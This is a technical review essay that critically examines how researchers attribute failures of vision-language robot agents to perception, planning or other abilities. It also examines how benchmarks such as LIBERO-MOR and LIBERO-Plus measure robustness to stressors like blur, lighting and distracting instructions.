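In one experiment, GPT-5.2 handled memory and planning while a VLM listed the objects it recognised in the robot's camera image. The robot completed 62.0% of the tasks. When Lim and colleagues replaced the VLM's list with a perfect one from the simulator and kept the tasks and the other two parts the same, success rose to 74.0%. The perfect list removed 12 of the 38 percentage points of failure, or about a third. The robot still failed 26% of the tasks, compared with 8% for people doing the same tasks.

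Lim and colleagues also removed objects from the perfect list at random.

| Object list | Success | Average steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 74.0% | 26.6 | 113,100 |
| 20% of objects dropped | 72.0% | 26.6 | 108,200 |
| 40% of objects dropped | 64.0% | 31.0 | 126,600 |
| From a VLM | 62.0% | 34.0 | 211,800 |

These differences come from very few tasks. The paper describes a subset of 45, with 15 from each tier, but 74.0% of 45 isn't a whole number. All the success rates would be consistent with 50 tasks, in which case the robot completed 37, 36, 32 and 31. Dropping a fifth of the objects would then have meant one fewer completed task. Lim and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each condition.

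They also give no success rates by tier for this experiment, though they write that the losses were concentrated in the Long-horizon tasks, where an object missed early affects later steps. We would expect this from the formula, but without the figures we can't tell how strong the pattern was.

The main results use perfect object lists for all 300 tasks, so they offer a rough check on how errors other than recognition errors compound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 85.0% of Basic tasks. If its chance of failure depended only on the number of objects, it should complete between 55% and 74% of Long-horizon tasks, which involve 3.72 objects on average. It completed 82.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the same calculation predicts between 22% and 47%, and it completed 20.0%. These errors seem to compound less than predicted for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and slightly more than predicted for Gemini 2.5 Flash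 Lite.

### Random and systematic misses

The VLM's list led to slightly worse results than randomly dropping 40% of the objects. Lim and colleagues conclude that the VLM's errors were systematic, meaning it tended to miss the objects that mattered for the task. For example, it might miss a refrigerator the robot needed.

Repeated looks help with random misses but not with systematic ones. Suppose a task needs three objects and the model misses 40% of objects at each look. If every look is independent, the chance of missing an object three times in a row is 0.4^3, or 6.4%, so after three looks the robot finds all three objects 82% of the time (0.936^3). Now suppose the model always misses the same 40% of object types. The chance of finding all three is then 0.6^3, or 22%, however many times the robot looks. A test on single pictures would score both models at 60%.

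In the random condition, the robot could recover a dropped object by moving closer to it, which may be why the 20% drop hurt performance so little. But a VLM that can't recognise a refrigerator may miss it even up close.

The explanation is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The gap between 64.0% and 62.0% probably amounts to one task. Lim and colleagues also don't report what share of objects the VLM missed. If it missed half of them, random misses at the same rate might have hurt performance just as much. A fairer test would measure the VLM's miss rate and then drop objects at random at that rate. GPT-5.2 did use far more tokens with the VLM than with 40% of the objects dropped, which suggests that the VLM's errors affected the robot differently from random misses.

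Stressors such as camera noise, poor lighting and occlusion could make this problem worse, although this experiment includes none. Camera noise changes from one frame to the next, so a second look may help. But if the room is dark or a glass is hidden behind a jug, the robot may need to turn on a lamp or change its viewpoint before looking again helps.

### Limits of oracle substitution

A perfect object list from the simulator can contain information that no camera would provide. It gives the identity and state of each listed object, even one that appears in the picture only as a dark shape at the edge. Some of the 12 points gained may therefore be unattainable for any VLM.

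The setup also made the VLM's task easier. The VLM only had to name types of object, and the simulator then supplied the identity of every visible object of that type. If it named a cup and three cups were visible, all three went on the list. The robot's memory also contained a correct inventory of every room, so it listed the kitchen's refrigerator even if the robot had never recognised one. Without this help, the VLM's success rate would probably have been lower and the gap larger.

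Dropping objects tests only one kind of recognition error, since a robot can also see an object but misjudge its state. *UniPlan* (2026) sorted a planning system's failures by cause. Misread states caused failures in 7.49% of all cases, compared with 3.69% for missed objects and misjudged relationships combined.

The result of a substitution also depends on which component researchers replace first. In one invented example, the object list is good enough for half the tasks, the planner makes the right choices in 40% of them, and the two fail independently.

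| | Current planner | Perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Current object list** | 20% | 50% |
| **Perfect object list** | 40% | 100% |

Perfect recognition adds 20 points with the existing planner, but 50 points if the planner has already been fixed. The gains differ because many tasks fail for both reasons, so neither figure is the true contribution of recognition. Testing all four combinations of original and fixed components shows this overlap. Averaging each component's gain over the two orders of fixing them attributes 35 of the 80 lost points to recognition and 45 to planning.

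*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that giving robots perfect perception brought no significant improvement, while help with planning and navigation raised success on tasks that involved exploring or handling objects. The paper concludes that advanced VLMs already see well enough, but better perception might still help once navigation works, because a robot that can't reach an object gains little from recognising it. Adding perfect perception to the robots that already had help with navigation would test this.

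## Assigning a failed task to the ability that caused it

Lim and colleagues used oracle substitution to measure how many failures a perfect object list would prevent across a whole set of tasks. An engineer investigating a single failure, such as a broken glass, needs to know what went wrong in that trial. Researchers have four ways to find out.

| Method | What it needs | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
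| Separate questions for each skill | A set of questions per skill | A score for each skill |
| Joint scoring | The model's description and its action from the same trial | How often each is right or wrong when the other is |
| Reference outputs | Each component's output, a correct version of it, and a way to rerun the trial | The earliest correction that rescues the task |
| Error labels | A record of the failure and a list of possible causes | The share of failures with each label |

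Only the method with reference outputs changes something in the failed trial and checks whether the outcome changes too. The other three show which errors accompany failure, so they provide weaker evidence of its cause.

### Separate questions for each skill

Yang and colleagues took an early step in this direction with EmbodiedBench, which divides whole tasks into six subsets. The base subset holds ordinary tasks. The other five make success depend more on one ability:

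- common sense, where the instruction describes a refrigerator as something that keeps food fresh
- complex instructions, where the request sits in a longer and partly irrelevant text
- spatial awareness, where the instruction identifies an object by its position
- visual appearance, where it identifies an object by colour or shape
- long action sequences

A subset may not test the ability it is named for. Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without images in the two household environments. On the visual appearance subset, its success rate rose from 46% to 52% in one environment and from 68% to 74% in the other. Each rise is only three tasks out of 50, so it may be chance, but a test of visual appearance should get much harder without images. The model receives a list of available actions and text feedback on failed actions, which may reveal enough to find the target.

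*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests each skill with separate questions instead of whole tasks. It has 4,469 items covering 14 skills. Pointing, drawing boxes, following movements and spatial reasoning account for three skills each. The other two, working out how far a task has progressed and predicting the next action, belong to planning. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-5 scored highest, at 52.2%, while five volunteers scored 89.4% on a subset of the questions.

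Qi and colleagues then diagnosed failures at three levels, using GPT-4o:

1. Their "horizontal" diagnosis uses 35 simulated household episodes, which they split into steps that each test one skill. To put an apple in the sink, the model has to choose the next action, locate the sink, plan a path to it, judge its direction, mark it in the picture, and predict the movement that puts the apple inside. An episode succeeds only if every answer is right.
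2. Their "vertical" diagnosis takes one skill at a time and sorts the wrong answers by what went wrong.
3. Their cross-skill diagnosis pools these errors and classes each as perceptual, reasoning or mixed.

In the household episodes, perceptual and spatial skills accounted for 88% of failures, but they also accounted for most of the steps. In the apple episode, they make up four of the six steps, so they would account for about 67% of failures there if every step were equally likely to fail.

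Across all the skills, 54.8% of GPT-4o's errors were perceptual and 22.4% were reasoning errors. Qi and colleagues conclude that poor perception causes many apparent reasoning failures. In one spatial question, the model mistook a poster for the journal it was asked about, then worked out the position of the wrong object. In planning questions, the most common problem was misunderstanding an action on screen. The error breakdown covers only GPT-4o, an old model, so the proportions may not hold for current VLMs.

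This finding also shows a weakness of separate question sets, because a low planning score could come from a failure to recognize what is in the picture. One remedy would be to ask each planning question twice, once with the picture alone and once with a correct written description added. If the description raises the score a lot, recognition errors caused much of the apparent planning weakness.

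Qi and colleagues ran a rougher version of this test. Their system, BEAR-Agent, gives a model tools that draw boxes around named objects, map the spatial relations between them, and draw movements on the picture. With these tools, GPT-5's score rose 9.1 points, to about 61%. This supports the view that missing visual information limits the model's performance. But the tools closed only about a quarter of the gap to the human score, and the spatial map also does some of the model's reasoning for it.

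A skill score can also reflect the answer format. Qwen2.5-VL-32B pointed to the right part of an object 42.7% of the time, but its boxes around object parts had an average intersection over union of 0.017. A model that can put a point on a handle should be able to draw a box that overlaps it, so the low box score is more likely due to wrongly scaled coordinates than to poor recognition.

### Scoring perception and action in the same trial

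Skill scores come from other questions, so they don't show what the model perceived in the failed trial. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores perception and action together. Its benchmark tests navigation past obstacles for wheelchair users, people with visual impairments, humanoid robots, four-legged robots and drones.

For drones and four-legged robots, the model receives a few frames from the route and outputs a series of moves, each with a distance forward, a distance sideways and a turn. The action counts as a success if the moves take the robot to the goal without a collision. Perception counts as correct if the model's text names the right category of obstacle, such as ground or overhead. The table shows the percentage of trials with each combination of perception and action results.

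| Model | Right name, success | Wrong name, success | Right name, failure | Wrong name, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 33.2 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5 | 37.6 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 39.7 | 12.8 | 30.1 |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9 | 40.4 | 10.4 | 34.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.5 | 20.1 | 16.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 23.3 | 63.4 |

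For each model, the two success columns add up to within 0.1 points of its published success rate for drones. This confirms which figures represent successes and suggests that the figures cover only drones, although Hu and colleagues describe them as covering all evaluated trajectories.

In the caption to these results, Hu and colleagues use "pure planning failure" for trials in which the model names the obstacle correctly but still fails. In the text, they warn that errors in locating the obstacle or adapting to the user may also contribute. Suppose a drone is approaching a branch and the model correctly names an overhead obstacle. Three different errors could still make the trial fail, and all three would be recorded in the same column. The model might make a spatial error, placing the branch to the left when it is straight ahead. It might place the branch correctly but ignore it, because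 a branch at that height wouldn't matter to a four-legged robot. Or it might choose the right detour but output the wrong distances.

Naming the right category is also weak evidence that the model saw the obstacle. Hu and colleagues sort obstacles into four categories, so if the model chooses among those four, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Five of the seven models named the right category in about 30% of trials or fewer.

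Naming the obstacle correctly made little difference to whether the flight succeeded. No model showed a larger gain than InternVL3.5-8B, which succeeded in 68% of trials when it named the obstacle correctly and 61% when it named it incorrectly. Llama-3.2-11B did slightly worse with the correct name (21%) than with an incorrect one (26%).

Hu and colleagues note that wrong names coincide with most failures for the two models they count as weakest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Molmo2-8B. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the large number in the last column is close to what chance would produce. The model got the name wrong in 71.9% of all trials and failed in 86.7%. If naming and flying were independent, both would go wrong in 62.3% of trials (0.719 × 0.867), and the actual figure is 63.4%.

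One possible reason is that a drone can fly nearly straight over a low obstacle, whatever the model calls it. Another is that the model doesn't use its description to choose the moves. Joint scoring can't distinguish these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to correct the description and see whether the moves change.

### Comparing each component with a correct output

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes corrections of this kind with CanTest, a system for testing agents that follow written instructions through simulated buildings. CanTest divides an agent into four abilities and obtains a reference output for each.

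| Ability | Agent's output | Reference output |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Names and boxes for visible objects | Names and boxes from a separate image-recognition model |
| Memory | A description of what it has passed | A record of the objects visible along the way |
| Planning | A route | A near-shortest route from a program with the full map |
| Decision | The next action | The action in the agent's own plan |

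A language model compares the object names and memory descriptions, and intersection over union measures how well the boxes match. For routes, the error is

planning error = 1 − nDTW

where nDTW, short for normalised dynamic time warping, matches up points along the two routes in order and measures how close they are. Identical routes have an nDTW of 1 and therefore an error of 0.

Since some errors are harmless, CanTest checks each one in a failed trial. It returns to the moment of the error, replaces the agent's output with the reference output, and lets the agent continue. If the task now succeeds, the error counts as a cause. If several errors pass this test, CanTest assigns the failure to the earliest.

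CanTest also searches for instructions that make an agent fail. A language model writes initial instructions from lists of rooms and objects, and CanTest alters them slightly or heavily to produce new ones. Each instruction gets a score based partly on the size of the error that caused a failure, and instructions with higher scores are more likely to become the starting point for the next round. To keep the search from concentrating on one ability, CanTest multiplies that part of the score by

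weight = average number of failures per ability ÷ number of failures for this ability

Suppose the search finds 40 perception failures, 10 memory failures, 25 planning failures and 25 decision failures. Dividing the average of 25 by each count gives memory failures a weight of 2.5 and perception failures a weight of about 0.6.

Chen and colleagues compared CanTest with three other test generation methods on three navigation agents. CanTest found 23% to 34% more failures than VLATest, the best of the other methods. It still found more failures for all four abilities when the other methods also used its reference outputs and attribution method.

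These counts don't measure how often each ability fails in normal use, because CanTest searches for failures that are still rare among those it has collected. For the agent ApexNav, perception caused 29% of the failures CanTest found, the largest share, and decision caused 24%. With randomly generated instructions and the same attribution method, decision caused the largest share, at 31%, and perception caused 25%. Changing how the tests are generated could therefore change which ability an engineer repairs first.

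To check the reference outputs, Chen and colleagues substituted them for the faulty ability's output in each failed task and counted how many tasks then succeeded. The repair rates ranged from 81.3% for memory errors in ApexNav to 96.7% for decision errors in another agent, Mem2Ego. They take this as evidence that the references are accurate. But CanTest had already used the same kind of replacement to identify the causes, so under a strict reading of its rule, every repair should have worked. Some could have failed because the agents behave differently from run to run.

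High repair rates also don't prove that the attribution is right, because some references give the agent much more help than others. The reference route comes from a program with access to the target's location. An agent that fails to recognise a green door may therefore succeed once it has that route, even if nothing was wrong with its planning. Assigning the failure to the earliest cause helps only if correcting perception at that moment would also have let the agent complete the task. Correcting one frame may not be enough if the agent would miss the door again on the next.

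The decision reference has a different problem because it is the agent's own plan. Following a bad plan into a wall doesn't count as a decision error, but sensibly departing from the plan does.

CanTest also needs access to each component's output, which a model that maps images directly to movements doesn't provide. And it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and supply correct answers. For real robots, Chen and colleagues suggest that people could annotate selected moments, but they haven't tested this.

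### Labelling errors after the failure

In labelling, a person or a model examines a failure and chooses its cause from a list, without rerunning the task. Qi and colleagues, for example, classified wrong answers as perceptual or reasoning errors without correcting the perception behind them.

In *AgentVQA*, a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five domains, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) had a model label its own mistakes. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to explain its reasoning with each answer. After reading a sample of its mistakes, they drew up a list of error types for each domain. Gemini then chose the single best label for each mistake, given the picture, the options, the correct answer, its own wrong answer and its reasoning.

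| Domain | Most common error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and apps | Failing to locate the right button or field | 78% |
| Games | Misreading the state of the game | 71% |
| Robotics | Misjudging positions or orientations | 65% |
| Spatial planning | Misjudging depth or layout from the camera's viewpoint | 62% |
| First-person video | Misinterpreting a movement | 39% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that failures arise mainly before planning, while the model is identifying what the scene contains and how it is arranged. This agrees with BEAR's result for GPT-4o, a much older model than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

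The labels could still be wrong. Gupta and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and describe them as accurate and consistent, but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. If they split the check evenly across domains, they reviewed 20 labels in each. Even if all 20 were right, the true error rate in that domain could plausibly be as high as 14%. Reviewers who see a reasonable label may also accept it even if they would have chosen a different one. Having two people label the same failures without seeing Gemini's choices would measure agreement better.

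Gemini may also mislabel its own mistakes, because a model's written explanation may not match how it arrived at the answer. If it misread the picture but wrote a sensible account of the scene, the mistake could look like a logical slip. A logical slip can also be labeled as a visual error, because Gemini has the correct answer when it labels the mistake and may report a visual error that didn't occur to explain why its own answer was different.

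The list of labels also limits the result. Robotics has five: misjudging space, misidentifying an object, misunderstanding how actions unfold over time, breaking down while reasoning, and selecting an option that contradicts the reasoning. None is specifically for choosing a bad plan, so a planning error would have to go under actions or reasoning. Gemini could reject every label, but it had to choose just one when several applied. Spatial errors also had many chances to occur, since some of the robotics questions require grasp positions or movement paths.

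### Labelling the stage where a run failed

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* assigns failures by stage instead of by reading explanations. Its household agent first explores and records the objects and relations it needs, then plans from that record without looking at any more images. The attribution uses three stages:

- The record is missing something or contains a mistake.
- The simulator can't carry out the chosen action as intended, for example because the object is out of reach.
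- The actions work, but the task still doesn't reach its goal.

Each failure counts against the earliest stage that blocked the task. Averaged over three model sizes, the agent failed to record a usable scene in 2.3% of tasks in VirtualHome and 4.5% in ALFWorld, both household simulators. Only another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed at a later stage. Scene recording therefore accounted for all the VirtualHome failures and about four fifths of those in ALFWorld.

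The paper calls this causal attribution, but it doesn't correct the record in a failed task and rerun the task. The label also covers more than visual recognition. In one example, the agent missed a fork that blended into the tabletop. In others, it searched plausible places but ran out of steps before finding the object. A better search plan might have fixed those failures without better recognition.

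For comparison, the paper also tests VLMs that choose one action at a time. These models don't make a separate record, so they can't fail at that stage. If one never notices the fork and wanders until time runs out, the failure counts as not reaching the goal. Qwen models run this way failed 48.8% of ALFWorld tasks by not reaching the goal, and many of those failures may be recognition errors.

A different experiment in the same paper is more informative about cause. It keeps the recorded scene fixed and changes only the planner. In ALFWorld, the 27-billion-parameter model had these success rates:

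| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Model writes the plan directly | 15.4% |
| Rules exclude impossible actions | 32.3% |
| Search compares possible plans | 29.2% |
| Rules and search together | 95.5% |

With the same record, better planning raised success by about 80 percentage points, so most of the simplest planner's failures can't have come from a record that made the task impossible. The percentages for the three weaker planners are consistent with 130 tasks, while the full system ran on all 134, but a difference of four tasks has little effect on such a large gap.

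This result is compatible with BEAR and AgentVQA, where perception causes most of the errors, because the share of failures due to each ability depends on how good the others are, as with oracle substitution. With the best planner, most of the few remaining failures came from the recorded scene.

### One failed errand, four verdicts

An invented example shows how the four methods can give different results. A robot has to fetch a glass that stands partly behind a jug on a table in a dim room. The VLM correctly lists a glass and a jug, but it draws the box around the glass too far to the right, clear of the jug. It writes that the glass is beside the jug and within easy reach, and plans to grasp it directly. The arm knocks over the jug.

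Suppose the same VLM scored 95% on recognition questions, 75% on spatial reasoning and 60% on planning. In a simulated copy of the errand, correcting the box makes the planner move the jug first, and the robot succeeds.

| Method | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each skill | Planning has the lowest score | Probably planning |
| Joint scoring | The names were right and the action failed | Something other than naming the objects |
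| Reference outputs | A corrected box rescues the task | Perception |
| Error labels | The explanation puts the glass beside the jug | Spatial reasoning |

The diagnosis based on the skill scores is the weakest because it uses no evidence from the errand, so it would be the same if the robot had dropped the glass. The joint scores rule out a failure to name the objects, but an engineer who takes them as proof of bad planning might spend weeks fixing a planner that works when it gets the right box.

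The labels "spatial reasoning" and "perception" describe the same mistake here: the model put the glass in the wrong place. The labels differ because researchers draw the line between seeing and reasoning in different places. A person labelling the failure might choose perception after looking at the box, or planning after looking only at the list of steps.

The corrected box provides the best evidence because it shows that one change would have made the errand succeed. But the cause it points to also depends on the robot's software. If the planner reads only the objects' names and ignores their boxes, correcting the box has no effect. The robot then succeeds only with a corrected plan, so the failure counts as one of planning rather than perception, even though the VLM made exactly the same mistakes.

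The box also doesn't show whether the dim light caused the mistake. The jug might have caused the same mistake in full daylight, so someone would have to repeat the errand with the lamp on to find out.

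## Separating the effects of stressors on robots that act

Repeating a robot's failed errand with the lamp on tests whether poor lighting caused the failure, but only with one trial. In simulation, researchers run the same kind of experiment thousands of times. They change one factor, keep the task, starting state and success test the same, and count how many more runs fail. Repeating the comparison with smaller and larger changes to that factor shows whether success falls gradually, drops sharply at some point, or disappears with the first small change.

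Most of this evidence concerns VLAs, which turn pictures and an instruction directly into movements. A VLA's success rate can show which input or output the stressor damaged, but not which ability failed. If an arm misses a glass because the camera image was blurred, the model may have failed to recognise the glass, misjudged its distance or closed the gripper too late.

In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to measure abilities separately by using six groups of tasks, each varying the demands on one ability. The 12 VLAs they tested did worst on spatial reasoning, averaging 13.0%. But the researchers acknowledge that changing one object or position can alter the demands on several abilities at once.

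### Twenty-two stressors, one at a time

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest single-factor test. It adds 22 stressors to the 40 tasks of LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as putting a bowl in a drawer.

| Where the stressor acts | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 10 | Motion blur, occlusion, changed brightness |
| Language | 4 | Paraphrases, typing errors, distracting clauses |
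| Proprioception (the robot's readings of its own position) | 3 | Noisy or missing readings |
| Action | 3 | Delayed or dropped commands |
| Environment | 2 | Extra objects, changed weight and friction |

Each model is tested in 13,200 stressed runs (22 stressors × 3 severities × 40 tasks × 5 starting set-ups) and 200 clean runs for reference, for a total of 93,800 runs across seven models. In the results below, the first two columns are success rates, and the others are retention, the stressed score divided by the clean one.

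| Model | Clean | Stressed | Overall retention | Vision | Language | Proprioception | Action | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% | 65% | 58% | 69% | 67% | 70% | 79% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50% | 59.50% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 52% | 66% | 79% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | 62% | 61% | 59% | 60% | 61% | 79% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00% | 57.38% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 59% | 76% |
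| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 52% | 54% | 46% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% | 53% | 51% | 49% | 45% | 59% | 67% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | 50% | 39% | 58% | 56% | 57% | 70% |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA are tied on clean runs, but GR00T-N1.7 leads by 7.71 points under stress. One of the 22 stressors, distracting clauses in the instruction, accounts for 2.8 of those points, more than a third of the gap. GR00T-N1.7 succeeds in 63.0% of runs with distracting clauses and AVA-VLA in 1.3%. On the other three language stressors, AVA-VLA does better, at 57.9% against 52.3%. Its low overall language score would therefore mislead a buyer about how it handles typing errors.

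OpenVLA-OFT has the same weakness. It keeps between 64.3% and 66.8% of its clean score under paraphrases, vague instructions and typing errors, but only 0.4% when the instruction includes distracting clauses.

Averaging over models also hides how much they differ. Under motion blur, mean retention is 45.93%, but individual models range from 2.32% for UniVLA to 68.59% for TBD-VLA. Delayed commands give a similar mean, 47.72%, but a much narrower range, from 42.34% to 58.76%. So delay is a problem for all seven models, while the damage from blur depends mainly on the model.

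Vision supplies 10 of the 22 stressors, so it counts five times as much as environment in the overall score. Giving each of the five domains equal weight raises the score of UniVLA, the weakest model in vision, by 4.6 points but doesn't change the ranking of the seven models.

### How damage grows with severity

Results at the three severities show that stressors can do similar damage on average but in quite different ways. These are success rates for some of the most distinct cases.

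| Stressor | Model | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | π0.5 | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| Motion blur | UniVLA | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Missing proprioception | TBD-VLA | 68.0% | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| Missing proprioception | UniVLA | 51.5% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| Delayed commands | OpenVLA-OFT | 59.0% | 44.0% | 14.5% |
| Distracting instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

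π0.5 and TBD-VLA look equally good under mild blur, but one of them fails almost completely under strong blur. A developer who tested only mild blur would miss this. UniVLA already fails at the mildest setting, so stronger blur can't make its performance any worse.

These curves can be hard to interpret even when only one stressor changes. At the mild setting for missing proprioception, the test drops 10% of the readings and replaces each with the previous reading. At the medium setting, it drops half of them and replaces them with zeros. TBD-VLA's fall from 68.0% to 39.5% could therefore come from losing more readings or from receiving false ones, since the model can treat a zero as a real position.

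The severities aren't comparable between stressors either. The mildest image compression sets JPEG quality to 90 out of 100, a change few people would notice, while the mildest occlusion covers a tenth of the picture. Occlusion has the lowest mean retention of all 22 stressors, at 32.70%, but different severity settings could change that ranking.

### A loss that may not come from the stressors

Many of the mildest settings look nearly harmless, yet the models perform much worse under them. Averaged over all 22 stressors, π0.5 falls from 97.0% on clean runs to 70.6% at the mild setting, and then by only another 17 points from mild to strong. When the brightness is changed, it scores about 74% or 75% at every severity. If the change in brightness itself caused this 23-point drop, a much larger change should cause a larger drop.

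This pattern looks even stranger next to the results in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026), which used the same 40 tasks. There, UniVLA still scored 88.8% under lighting changes as large as a fourfold change in brightness. In LIBERO-MOR, the smallest change in brightness lowers its score from 79.0% to 56.0%.

Something common to all the stressed runs, possibly the time limit, may therefore be lowering the scores. Chen and colleagues stop every run after 220 steps, while Sawada and Kasahara allow 520 for the longest group of tasks, which makes up a quarter of the benchmark. If the limit cut off those tasks only in the stressed runs, π0.5 could score at most about 75% in those runs, close to what it gets under the least harmful stressors.

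Two facts count against this explanation. Chen and colleagues state that the same limit applied to the clean runs, and π0.5 exceeded 75% under stress, scoring 75.5%, 82.0% and 93.0% with one, three and five extra objects on the table. That rise is odd, because clutter should make the tasks harder. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so π0.5 succeeded in 35 more runs with five extra objects than with one, too many to attribute to chance.

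Running the stressor code with every strength set to zero would test whether the procedure itself lowers the scores. The result could change the headline figures substantially. If π0.5's true unstressed score under these conditions were 75%, its overall retention would be 84% instead of 65%. Comparisons between severities, such as the fall from 65.0% to 0.5% under motion blur, are safer for now because they don't depend on the clean score.

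### The same benchmark with other stressors

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks, one at a time. The table gives the clean success rate of four of the ten models tested and how many percentage points each lost.

| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean success** | **76.5%** | **97.1%** | **94.2%** | **95.2%** |
| Camera viewpoint | 75.4 | 37.4 | 78.4 | 90.9 |
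| Robot's starting pose | 72.4 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 44.9 |
| Language | 49.7 | 15.6 | 33.2 | 23.4 |
| Lighting | 72.1 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| Background | 51.2 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Blur and fog | 57.2 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 69.9 |
| Object layout | 44.9 | 20.0 | 23.8 | 60.9 |

The success rate of OpenVLA, the oldest of the four designs, drops to 1.1% with a new camera viewpoint and 4.4% in changed light. Both rates are close to zero, so the similar losses of 75.4 and 72.1 points show only that each stressor removed nearly everything the model could do. The effects of different stressors are easier to distinguish in the stronger models. A new background barely changes OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, but starting the arm in a different pose eliminates most of it.

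The losses for background and lighting are small, whereas even the mildest stressors in LIBERO-MOR lower OpenVLA-OFT's score by more than 20 points. The two sets of stressors differ, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that LIBERO-MOR's mildest stressors themselves cause that drop.

To explain this profile, Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera, leaving only the camera that watches the scene. The loss from lighting rose from 11.3 to 27.1 points, and the loss from a new viewpoint rose from 37.4 to 78.5, though other differences in training could account for some of this. In a separate test, several models still succeeded in roughly 43% to 67% of runs when the scene camera was completely black, but almost never when both cameras were black. The wrist camera probably explains much of the resistance to poor light, so a robot with only one camera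 may not share it.

The layout score hides the difference between two effects. Adding unfamiliar objects only slightly lowered the success of π0, UniVLA and several other models, but moving the target object lowered it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects would be.

LIBERO-Plus also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels, based on how four chosen models perform rather than on the physical severity of the change. A task is at level 1 if all four models solve it and at level 5 if none do. Those models' scores must therefore fall from 100% to zero across the levels, regardless of how much the camera or lighting changes.

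### Robust to language, or not listening

If a robot's score holds steady when its instruction is reworded, the robot may have understood the new wording, or it may not be using the instruction at all. Fei and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on the tasks that involve putting an object in a basket. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and recorded runs show models still picking up the original object. One model picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

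In *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), the robot gets a paraphrased instruction or, as a control, an instruction for another task, random English words, or no instruction. The paper reports that ACT, one of the two types of model tested, was largely unaffected by language changes. If the benchmark had used only paraphrases, this result could have been mistaken for good comprehension.

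But a model that ignores its instructions shouldn't fail because of an extra clause, and OpenVLA-OFT fails nearly every run with distracting clauses in LIBERO-MOR. LIBERO-Plus also includes distracting instructions, such as "before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove", yet the model lost only 15.6 points across all of that benchmark's language changes. Joint training on all four groups of tasks doesn't explain the difference, because Fei and colleagues also tested a jointly trained version, which lost 14.0 points.

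The way LIBERO-MOR adds the clauses, or the software that passes them to the model, might cause failures unrelated to the clauses' meaning. Chen and colleagues suggest examining the instruction format, among other things. A simple check would be to add the same number of meaningless words instead. If the model still failed, the length or format of the text would be the cause, rather than the distraction.

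### When several stressors occur together

Single-factor tests miss combinations of stressors that are common in real kitchens, where a dim room also makes the camera blur moving objects. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of stressors on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs each. The model succeeded in 82.1% of runs with changed lighting, 71.5% with blur or fog, and 54.0% with both.

The 54.0% success rate is lower than expected, but how much lower depends on how we assume the stressors combine. If their losses added up, success would be 97.1 − 15.0 − 25.6 = 56.5%, only slightly above the actual result. If each stressor removed its usual share of whatever success remained, it would be 97.1 × (82.1 ÷ 97.1) × (71.5 ÷ 97.1), or about 60.5%.

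For a changed viewpoint with blur or fog, the two rules disagree about whether the pair does more or less damage than expected. Success was 57.3% and 71.5% under each stressor alone and 36.7% under both, which is worse than the 42.2% predicted by multiplying but better than the 31.7% predicted by adding. Fei and colleagues use a multiplicative measure and find that pairs consistently do more damage than independent stressors would. Their statistical test gives clear results for 12 of the 15 pairs.

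Sawada and Kasahara went further by linking individual runs. They took 400 combinations of task and starting state and tested each under six stressors separately and then under all six at once, with the same settings. Two kinds of change can occur:

- An emergent failure is a case that succeeds under every stressor alone but fails under the combination.
- A compensated success fails under at least one stressor alone but succeeds under the combination.

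For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.50% of cases were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. The net change was therefore only 0.25 percentage points, although the outcome changed in 27.25% of cases. For another model, VLA-JEPA, the outcome changed in 34.5% of cases at the same severity. At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed 13.0% of the combined runs, and three quarters of those failures were in cases where it had passed all six separate tests.

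Compensated successes can occur by chance, without one stressor cancelling another, because each case is run six times under separate stressors and only once under the combination. If a model failed 3% of all runs at random, about 17% of cases would fail at least one of the six separate tests (1 − 0.97^6), and nearly all of those would succeed in the combined run.

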